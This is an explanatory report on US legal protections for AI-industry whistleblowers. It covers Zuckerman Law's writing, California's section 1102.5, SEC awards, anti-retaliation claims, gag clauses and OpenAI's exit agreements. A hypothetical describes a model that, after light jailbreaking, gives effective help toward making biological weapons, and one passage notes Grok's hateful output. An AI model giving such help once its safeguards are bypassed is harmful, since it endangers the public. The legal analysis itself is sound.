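# Zuckerman Law on legal protections for AI-industry whistleblowers

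## The firm, and what existing law leaves uncovered

Zuckerman Law is a Washington, DC, law firm that represents whistleblowers, who are people, usually insiders, who report wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. Some clients lost their jobs after making a report and sue under anti-retaliation laws, which let punished workers seek reinstatement or money. Others give information to a government agency in the hope of a whistleblower award, a share of the penalties the agency collects. Employees of AI companies have become more interested in this area of law since 2024, when a group from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly asked for better protection. No general federal law protects private-sector workers who report a danger, so what an AI employee can safely report depends on the state, the subject and who receives the report.

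Jason Zuckerman, the firm's principal, litigates retaliation and wrongful-discharge claims, as well as qui tam suits, in which a private person sues over fraud on the government and shares in the recovery. He was previously a senior legal adviser at the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers inside the federal government. Matthew Stock directs the firm's rewards practice. He represents whistleblowers who bring information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws against deceiving investors, the federal commodities regulator, or the tax authority. Stock is an accountant and former KPMG auditor, and he uses that training to help clients investigate complex financial frauds, according to Accounting Today's *Matthew Stock of Zuckerman Law*.

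The firm wrote about cybersecurity before it wrote about AI. In late 2020, news broke that hackers had used SolarWinds software to enter the networks of at least 200 of the company's customers, including federal agencies. Zuckerman and Dallas Hammer, who led the firm's cybersecurity practice, responded in early 2021 with a Bloomberg Law column, *SolarWinds Breach Shows Why Cybersecurity Whistleblowers Need Protection*. They wrote that no federal law specifically protected cybersecurity whistleblowers. They cited an employee who had pressed his company about access authorization and server stability, and who lost in a federal appeals court in 2020 because the judges saw no link between his reports and the laws listed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That 2002 statute protects employees, mainly of publicly traded companies, who report fraud on investors and certain other frauds. Hammer and Zuckerman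 conceded that such cases depend on their facts and that a similar report might succeed elsewhere.

Their remedy was a privacy bill then before Congress, which would have protected anyone who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the bill's rules, including those on information security. The column does not mention AI, but the bill's design matters for AI too, because this kind of protection works only where a legislature has first created duties that a company can break.

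The firm's pages for prospective clients describe existing law more favorably than the column does. Zuckerman Law's *What Laws Protect and Reward Whistleblowing About Cybersecurity?* says that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud on the government, offer a "strong remedy" against retaliation. The column says the same two laws give "inadequate, limited protection". Both descriptions can be true, because the remedies are good for a worker whose report qualifies, but many reports about security do not qualify.

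Zuckerman Law addresses AI itself in *How to Report Cyber, AI, and Emerging Technologies Fraud*, an undated page responding to the SEC's February 20, 2025 announcement of a new unit for cyber and emerging technologies. Fraud that uses AI is the first of the unit's seven priorities, and the firm's examples are investment businesses that allegedly lied about their AI. The rest is advice on how to send the SEC a tip and qualify for an award. The firm appears to have published nothing on three subjects that other lawyers have addressed: employees who report dangerous models, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill of May 2025), and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. No press quotation from its lawyers on those subjects has surfaced.

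### How US protection is built

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower protection is a collection of exceptions to that rule, and a worker is protected only if one of them fits their case.

Congress has written its exceptions industry by industry and subject by subject. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, gives several examples. One act protects railroad workers who report safety violations, and another protects food company employees who do the same. Any employee may file a workplace-safety complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Some of these statutes protect only reports of a breach of federal law, while others also cover reports of dangerous conditions that break no rule.

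Counts of the federal whistleblower laws vary depending on what they include. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer at the Washington firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, put the number at about 60 in June 2024, in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. The Washington Lawyers' Committee refers readers to a list of more than 120. The Committee says that 22 of the laws require the worker to complain to OSHA, with deadlines of 30 to 180 days, so an employee who spends a few months working out which law applies can lose the claim.

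None of these federal laws is about AI safety. Congress also does not always include whistleblower protections when it regulates a related field. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, told TechTarget that the 2022 federal act on reporting cyber incidents has no whistleblower section.

State statutes fill part of the gap, and they differ most on what a worker may report. California requires a suspected violation of law. Illinois also protects employees who report activity by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Illinois rule covers workers in every industry. New York also protects reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections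 for AI Employees*.

Protection is much narrower elsewhere. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes a Georgia worker named Coward, whom MCG Health fired after she blamed severe understaffing for a patient's attempted suicide. Her claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime and the court treated it as a matter of internal policy.

Where no statute applies, a dismissed worker may still have a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which is a claim that judges created. The worker argues that the dismissal violates a policy so well established that it overrides the employer's freedom to fire. Each state's courts decide which policies qualify.

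### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Most companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in California, so the most important statute for their staff is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains that the section binds almost every private and public employer in the state. It protects employees, but its wording does not cover independent contractors, who are common in AI work.

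A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. Whether a report is protected depends on its content and who receives it. Under section 1102.5, it must concern a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation. The section also protects workers who refuse to take part in something illegal. It applies even when making such reports is part of the employee's job, which matters to safety testers because they are employed to find faults.

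Amendments and court decisions have broadened the section. It once covered only reports to government agencies about breaches of state or federal law. By 2022, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), it also covered reports about breaches of local law and reports that involve only a co-worker or a third party.

The section protects disclosures only to certain recipients. An employee may report to the police or another government agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Testimony to a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry is also protected. Disclosures to journalists or the general public are not, so the section does not cover an engineer who posts test results online, however serious the results.

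Employers may not adopt a policy that stops staff from making these reports. Shouse Law Group, a California law firm that reproduces the statute, says the civil fine is up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That sum is trivial for a large AI company, and an employee's suit for lost pay and other harm is the greater deterrent.

### A dangerous model that breaks no law

The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the limits of the statute with a hypothetical case that is easy to extend. A safety tester in San Francisco finds that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and no law or regulation forbids the release. The tester tells a manager, then a state agency, and is dismissed by the company.

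Federal law offers the tester almost no protection. The laws that protect railroad and food-plant workers do not apply, and neither does the protection for employees who complain to OSHA about working conditions, because the tester has made no such complaint. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would apply only if the company had also deceived investors or committed another fraud the act lists.

Section 1102.5 comes closer to protecting the tester, who is an employee and reported to two recipients the statute lists. But the claim fails because the report reveals no violation of law. Oddly, a tester who reasonably but wrongly believed that the release broke a consumer-protection law could qualify, while a colleague who reported the same danger but understood the law correctly could not. SB 53, which has protected some reports of catastrophic risk since January 2026, might protect this tester, but a worker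 who reports a smaller danger must still rely on section 1102.5.

The answer depends on the state. The same tester would have a good claim in Chicago under the Illinois danger standard, and probably one in New York under that state's. Ohio's whistleblower statute requires a criminal offence. In a case that Ali discusses alongside the Georgia one, two employees of a dental company lost under the Ohio statute because the court saw nothing criminal in what they had reported. Their public-policy claim survived, however, and a claim of that kind would be the tester's last option in Ohio.

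Lawyers disagree about whether that hope is justified. Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, recognise the public-policy claim and that a worker need not prove an actual violation. In his view, the claim should cover a developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact". Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, was more pessimistic in the same article. He said AI whistleblowers have little federal protection unless they can fit their concerns into a field where a statute already exists, such as securities fraud. If a company lies to investors about the risks of its AI, an employee may be protected for reporting the lie but not the risks themselves.

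Kohn was mostly talking about claims under state common law and Rapp about federal statutes, so both can be right. It is harder to tell whether Kohn is right about the states, especially California. Advocate Magazine's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* recounts that the state's leading case, *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), made such common-law claims an exception to employment at will. Shouse Law Group says the exception now applies when an employee is fired for refusing to violate a statute, performing a statutory duty, exercising a statutory right, or reporting an alleged violation of a statute of public importance.

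Every item on that list needs a statute. Kohn says that no one has to prove an actual violation, which helps a worker who was mistaken about whether the company broke a law but does much less for one who never thought any law was broken. A California court could find a policy against mass death somewhere in the state's criminal or public-health codes, and the Ohio case suggests that some judges will look beyond the whistleblower statute when safety is at stake. But the tester would learn whether a court agreed only after being fired and suing. The Institute for Law & AI says that even with a lawyer's help, workers often cannot predict whether common-law protection will apply.

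Kohn's own firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, is more cautious in print. Its *Don't Forget State Laws* warns that not all states recognise the claim, and its *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* directs AI workers to the programs of the SEC and the commodities regulator, which is close to Rapp's advice.

### The open letter and the Kim suit

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies identified the same gap in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote, in a passage quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, that ordinary protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter came shortly after the public learned that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign restrictive exit agreements.

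The signers asked the companies for anonymous channels for staff to reach the board, regulators and other bodies, a culture open to criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI replied that it supported government regulation and already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline gives a dismissed employee no grounds to sue. Gold, who thought a new law unlikely, suggested that companies write a promise of no retaliation into their contracts, which would at least give workers something to enforce.

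Two years later, an engineer named Devin Kim brought a claim under the older California statute. Kim had joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for its chatbot, Grok. He says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to its leadership. He sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court in June 2026. The first claim in his lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), is retaliation under section 1102.5(b).

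Kim feared that Grok might incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, so his lawyers have had to tie these safety fears to laws. *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relays a TechCrunch report, lists the fields they chose: internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. The lawyers also cite Grok's hateful output, in which the chatbot compared itself to Hitler, as proof that he was right to worry. That output helps show that the danger was real, but it does less to show that Kim had reasonable cause, when he complained, to think xAI was breaking the law. He cannot easily fall back on SB 53 either, because he was dismissed before it took effect.

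The complaint centres on the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba and does not blame Musk for the dismissal. Kim's lawyers say Ba ignored Musk's direction to follow the law, eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* reported. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He has kept up his criticism in public, and in October he described Grok's risks and his dismissal at a New York City Council hearing, which Kang (2026) covered for the Korea Daily in *xAI Safety*. No court had tested the claims by June 2026, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

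## Reporting an AI company to the SEC

An AI employee with a safety complaint usually has to tie it to a law, as Devin Kim had to. Securities law is one option, because a company that raises money may not lie to its investors, and some of what AI companies tell investors concerns safety. Zuckerman Law's guide to reporting AI fraud explains how to take evidence of such a lie to the SEC. An employee who does so may earn a whistleblower award and may gain protection against retaliation, each under different conditions.

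### How the SEC pays an award

Congress created the awards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate. To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must provide original information, meaning facts they know independently or their own analysis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they must also come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask them about the subject.

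The whistleblower or a lawyer submits the tip on the SEC's website, or sends a paper Form TCR (for "tip, complaint or referral") by mail or fax. A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully prevent this, because the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede such reports. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous needs a lawyer to file the tip but, as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto point out, must still eventually give the SEC their name to claim an award.

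SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. If a case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for a share. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected.

Suppose a court orders an AI company to pay $20 million and the SEC collects all of it. The whistleblower would get between $2 million and $6 million. If the court orders only $800,000, the whistleblower gets nothing because the case falls below the threshold. The threshold applies to the sum ordered, but the percentage applies to the sum collected. If the court orders $20 million and the company has only $800,000 left, the whistleblower still qualifies, for $80,000 to $240,000. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had saved its staff a lot of time. The whistleblower received no money because the SEC had not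 yet collected any.

Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% of the money it collects if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing the whistleblower did counts against them. The presumption can apply when the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million. In larger cases the SEC weighs how important the information was and how much the person helped. Reporting the problem inside the company first can raise an award, while unreasonable delay lowers it. In 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who spends a year trying to fix a problem internally before going to the SEC could have their award raised for reporting it internally but lowered for the delay.

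The SEC turns down most people who apply for whistleblower awards. In fiscal 2025, it made awards to 48 people and turned down 275, often because the enforcement staff had never received the tip or had not used it.

Zuckerman Law's guide says the SEC awarded whistleblowers "over $225 million" in fiscal 2024. The correct figure is $255 million, according to the SEC's enforcement results. *Ringing the (Jingle) Bell* (Mocho, Magee and Kernisky, 2024) takes the same total from that year's annual report, so the guide probably has one digit wrong. The guide's count of nearly 25,000 tips is about right, but it presents the number as a sign of the program's growth without mentioning that two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

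### False statements about AI

The launch of the SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit prompted the guide. The unit replaced the SEC's crypto and cyber unit, but its creation did not change the law. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the SEC's AI cases as ordinary fraud theories applied to a new kind of company. Most involve "AI washing", which means exaggerating or inventing the AI in a product.

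Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled the earliest cases in March 2024. Delphia said it used machine learning to predict which companies would succeed, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found the claims false or misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Zuckerman Law cites both cases in a guide to earning whistleblower awards, but the combined penalties of $400,000 are less than half of what an award requires.

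The guide's other AI example is QZ Asset Management, which allegedly promised extraordinary weekly returns from its own AI while guaranteeing to protect all its clients' money. The guide also covers the social media startup IRL, whose founder, Abraham Shafi, raised about $170 million. Shafi allegedly told investors that users were arriving on their own while the company was spending millions on ads to attract them. The case matters to employees of AI labs, even though it didn't involve AI, because IRL was a private company.

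Nate, a private shopping startup that Quinn Emanuel discusses, is a closer match. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases. The government alleges that contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero". Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges.

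Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto tells employees of private companies that the SEC program may cover them if the company has filed a Form D, the notice of a share sale exempt from full registration. The form is useful evidence that a sale took place, but the ban on fraud applies to private share sales whether or not the company filed the form.

The false statement must also be material. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) explains that, under the Supreme Court's test, a statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that the truth significantly changed the overall picture. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is against how much harm it would do.

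### When a safety problem becomes fraud

Suppose the lab that employs the safety tester in San Francisco is raising money. It tells investors that, before releasing any model, it tests whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The tester knows that the company skipped those tests for its newest model. Misleading investors this way may violate securities law, and the tester can report it to the SEC.

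The lab would probably argue that the tests didn't matter to investors. The tester has a good answer under the balancing test, since an attack that used the model may be unlikely but could destroy the company. The wording of the lab's claim also matters, because a court might dismiss "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone, while a promise to test every model is specific and checkable.

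Existing AI cases offer limited guidance because they concern what a product could do, not how carefully the company had tested it. Velikodny discusses two closer cases from other industries. The SEC accused the mining company Vale of misrepresenting the safety of its dams before one collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. BNY Mellon's investment adviser paid $1.5 million after implying that its funds had all passed a quality review on environmental and social issues, when some holdings had no such review on record. A lab that claims to have run tests it skipped has made a similar misstatement. However, the SEC brought the BNY Mellon case under a statute for investment advisers, so it would have to use its general fraud rules against a lab.

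If the lab skipped the same tests and released the same model but had never told investors that it runs such tests, the public would be in just as much danger, but the lab would not have lied to anyone. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a private investors' suit, the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the SEC rule against misleading statements. An omission breaks the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A lab might therefore be liable if it advertised its extensive biological testing and left out the alarming results. It would probably not be liable if it had never mentioned testing.

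Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's list of what AI employees can report to the SEC includes "underlying safety concerns" and a failure to tell the public about major risks. After *Macquarie*, that list looks too broad, unless the employee can point to a statement that is misleading because it leaves out the risk. Reporting to the SEC therefore works best when a lab has made detailed safety promises, since employees have much less to report if it has made none.

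### Two claims against retaliation

An award may come years after the tip, if at all, but an employer can fire the whistleblower the same day. Two federal claims cover dismissal and other retaliation, and they differ on almost every practical point.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Publicly traded companies, subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and some contractors | Public and private companies |
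| Subject of the report | Suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A suspected breach of securities law |
| Who must receive it | A supervisor, a colleague with power to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Deadline | 180 days | Six years from the retaliation, or three from learning the key facts, and never more than ten |
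| Where to file | With OSHA, then in federal court if the Labor Department has not ruled within 180 days | Directly in federal court |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs |
| Forced arbitration | Not allowed | Courts have allowed it |

Both acts protect an employee whose suspicion was reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. They differ in how much back pay they provide. An engineer on $400,000 a year who is out of work for 18 months loses $600,000 in pay. Sarbanes-Oxley would restore that sum, and Dodd-Frank would double it to $1.2 million. But Sarbanes-Oxley can also compensate for harm such as emotional distress, and it keeps the dispute out of private arbitration, which AI employees may have agreed to in their contracts.

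The requirement to tell the SEC first comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, as most companies ask their staff to do, but not to the SEC. The company fired him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. By then he had also missed the 180-day deadline for Sarbanes-Oxley, so he had no claim under either act.

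The ruling is harder on employees of private AI labs. Somers's employer was publicly traded, so he could have filed a prompt complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. That act usually doesn't apply to private labs, and where it doesn't, an employee who reports investor fraud only to a manager has no claim under either Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) extended Sarbanes-Oxley to some private contractors of public companies, but those contractors managed public mutual funds, which is very different from selling an AI model to a listed customer.

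For these employees, the outcome depends on whom they tell first. If they write to the SEC before telling a manager, Dodd-Frank protects them even when the company punishes them for the internal report and doesn't know about the SEC one. The Supreme Court said so in *Digital Realty*. But the SEC's rules also give employees a reason to report internally, since the agency can increase an award for someone who used the company's internal channels. An employee can do both, but at a private lab it is safer to start with the SEC.

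Dodd-Frank can protect an employee who reports to the SEC even if the SEC never brings a case, as long as the employee reasonably believed that the company was breaking securities law. The safety tester could therefore gain protection by reporting the false claim about testing, even with no prospect of an award.

### What a stock-market listing changes

When an AI lab lists its shares, its employees can bring claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects reports to a manager. They gain this right when the company's SEC registration takes effect, not when it files the paperwork.

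Anthropic filed to go public on October 26 and planned to list on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). Its registration was still not effective when it began presenting the offering to investors on November 10 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading was due to start on Thursday, November 19 (Barmann, 2026). An Anthropic employee who reported investor fraud to a manager in October had no ordinary Sarbanes-Oxley claim, but one who makes the same report after the registration takes effect has one.

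OpenAI has put off its own offering, probably until 2027, Barmann reported, so its employees still depend on telling the SEC first. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been publicly traded for many years, as have Meta and Microsoft. But US courts have generally refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work abroad, so DeepMind's London staff are in a weaker position than their colleagues in California. xAI was private when it dismissed Kim, and its parent, SpaceX, was still preparing to go public when he sued.

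A listing also gives employees more to report. A private lab may make its claims to a few dozen investors in confidential presentations, but a public one must publish a prospectus and then regular reports, which a safety engineer can compare with what happens at work. The SEC's case against the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, concerned such documents. Quinn Emanuel says Kubient's offering materials boasted of its AI fraud detector's results, but the SEC alleged that it had analyzed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

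Working for a publicly traded company does not help an employee who reports only that a model is dangerous, because an honest company can release a dangerous model without defrauding anyone.

### Fewer cases, and a partial recovery in awards

The SEC now brings far fewer cases than it did two years ago. The table combines figures from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) with the number of awards for 2024 from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

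| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Money ordered | Whistleblower awards | Number of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $8.2 billion | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | 456 | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion as adjusted) | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | 348 | $1.1 billion | $158 million | 65 |

The adjusted figure for 2025 is the better guide because it leaves out sums that other proceedings had already covered. The SEC also lost 17% of its staff that year, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees.

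Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in that quarter, so the SEC awarded the whole $158 million in the following nine months. In February, Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, said in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) that he saw "reason for cautious optimism", and the later awards support that view. Smoak still thinks the agency has become stingier, even though the total more than doubled.

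The recovery is a poor guide to what a new tip is worth. The SEC pays awards after it has won a case and collected the money, so much of the 2026 total must come from cases it brought in earlier years. Awards for tips sent now will come from today's smaller penalties. The SEC (2026) reported $1.095 billion for the year, but a separate case had already satisfied $235 million of that, leaving $860 million. If whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC had collected every dollar, awards at the full 30% would come to $258 million. The true figure will be much lower, because many cases have no whistleblower and many defendants cannot pay.

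The SEC pays more attention to AI than these totals suggest, but it has brought few AI cases so far. By March 2026 it had charged only one AI-related fraud under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). In October its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). WilmerHale notes that Woodcock's priorities include harm to retail investors. That favors tips about listed companies over tips about private labs, whose investors are mostly large funds.

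Law firms have their own interest in these numbers. Lawyers who bring tips to the SEC commonly work for a contingency fee, a share of the client's award and nothing if there is no award, though Zuckerman Law's guide does not say how the firm charges. A lawyer on contingency has good reason to prefer a large fraud at a company that can pay, and much less reason to take a case the size of Delphia's. An employee with a smaller case may have to pay by the hour, or find a lawyer who will take the retaliation claim, where the employer may have to pay the legal costs.

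## Agreements that keep AI employees silent

Even an AI employee with good evidence, a suitable law and a willing lawyer may have signed a contract that seems to forbid any report. Employees usually sign one such contract when they join and often another when they leave, while the company is offering severance pay or controls their shares. A company cannot lawfully use these contracts to stop a report to the SEC, but employees who don't know that, or don't want to test it in court, may stay silent.

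### How the clauses deter a report

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from revealing specified information. At an AI lab, that can include most of what a safety engineer knows, such as test results and training methods. Bullock and Arnold write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that courts might refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage people from reporting. The employee would have to pay for a defense before learning whether the court would enforce the agreement.

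A non-disparagement agreement bars a person from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is based on public facts. An engineer who has signed one takes a risk by saying that a model's published test results look worrying.

Under a waiver of awards, the employee may report but gives up any whistleblower award, which can be worth millions of dollars. A lawyer who works for a share of the award would then earn nothing from the case, so the employee may have to report without a lawyer.

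Some contracts require employees to notify the company, or get its permission, before they speak to an agency. Doing so reveals who they are and gives the company time to respond. The video game company Activision Blizzard used a milder version in its separation agreements, which allowed reports to agencies but required former employees to tell the company if an agency contacted them for information. The hedge fund manager Two Sigma made departing staff state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had filed one had to lie or give up the money that came with signing. The SEC found that the requirement could expose whistleblowers.

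### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011, prohibits "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule lists enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, as an example.

The words "no person" extend the rule well beyond publicly traded employers. In 2023 the SEC used it against Monolith Resources, a private company, over its separation agreements. In 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements with its clients, the largest penalty for a violation of this rule alone, according to the SEC. The rule protects any "individual", including the independent contractors whom California's section 1102.5 leaves out.

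The rule applies to conduct and internal policies as well as contracts. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) gives the example of a company president who threatened to fire employees if they spoke to the agency during an investigation. Another example is Guggenheim Securities, whose code of conduct allowed staff to report to the government while its compliance manual required them to get approval first. Under the manual, the stricter policy applied in a conflict, so staff still needed approval.

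The SEC rule bans actions "to impede" a report, so an attempt can violate it even if the employee reports anyway. Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule. An employee who has signed an unlawful agreement cannot sue the company for the violation, but can send the SEC a copy of the agreement as a tip.

### KBR and the first court challenge

The SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording in April 2015, against the engineering firm and government contractor KBR. Witnesses in some of KBR's internal investigations had to sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced. KBR settled for $130,000 and agreed to tell past signers of their right to contact the government, according to Seyfarth's *SEC Cracks Down On Confidentiality Agreements*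 (2015).

Zuckerman Law's *SEC Combats Confidentiality Agreements* reports that Jason Zuckerman told the Washington Post that the order was "a huge win for corporate accountability and transparency" and that companies would have to revise their policies. It adds that he and two co-authors had written an article on such "de facto gag clauses." He also joined the Government Accountability Project in petitioning the Labor Department for stricter limits. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) responded with guidance against settlement terms that could impede whistleblowing.

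Collector's Coffee was the first company to challenge the rule in court. It had raised money for an auction website and for coffee houses where collectors could meet. The SEC alleged that more than a quarter of the money paid for its owner's lavish lifestyle. When some investors demanded refunds, the company made them promise not to talk to the SEC, and it later sued investors it suspected of breaking that promise. The SEC had sued the company for fraud in 2019 and later charged it with violating Rule 21F-17 too.

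Collector's Coffee argued that the SEC had exceeded its authority because the rule protects everyone, while the Dodd-Frank Act protects only employees. It also claimed a First Amendment right to sue over a broken contract. A magistrate judge rejected the company's motion to dismiss in May 2021, and Judge Victor Marrero adopted that decision in July. Marrero noted that the act defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information about a violation. The promises of silence were void as a matter of public policy, so the company had no constitutional right to enforce them.

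Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule* welcomes the decision and urges the SEC to keep enforcing the rule vigorously. The firm accepts that companies may use NDAs to protect intellectual property, but says they may not use them to bar lawful reports to the SEC or law enforcement. It says future challenges are unlikely to succeed, but one case can't establish that. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Collector's Coffee had an unusually bad case because it had sued its own investors for talking. The ruling also came before *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

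Companies accused over wording in agreements that they never enforced have settled, so no court has decided whether such wording impedes anyone, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

### From 14 cases to 35

Zuckerman Law's page reports 14 enforcement actions under the rule. That figure was correct in mid-2021 but is now far too low. The SEC's list had reached 34 by January 2025, and one more case has followed.

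Much of the growth came in fiscal year 2024, when the SEC brought a record 11 cases, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). It announced seven of them on September 9, 2024, all against publicly traded companies whose agreements made people waive whistleblower awards. The agreements expressly allowed reports to agencies, but the SEC treated the loss of the award as an impediment to reporting. KSTP's *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* lists the penalties, which ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare and totaled about $3 million.

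After the Two Sigma case in January 2025, the SEC brought no case under the rule until May 2026, when it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found that about 148 departing employees had given up their right to awards in return for severance pay. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, and the SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of it.

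The case was the first of its kind under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) notes that the fine was $1,000 per agreement and might become a benchmark. No later case appears to have been reported. The SEC still enforces the rule, but a company with a clause that violates it is much less likely to face a case now than in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

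The best-known agreements of this kind in the AI industry came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign one. He resigned in April 2024 and revealed in May that he had turned down the company's non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says he put the loss at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

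On May 17, Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. Departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the promise, could lose their vested equity.

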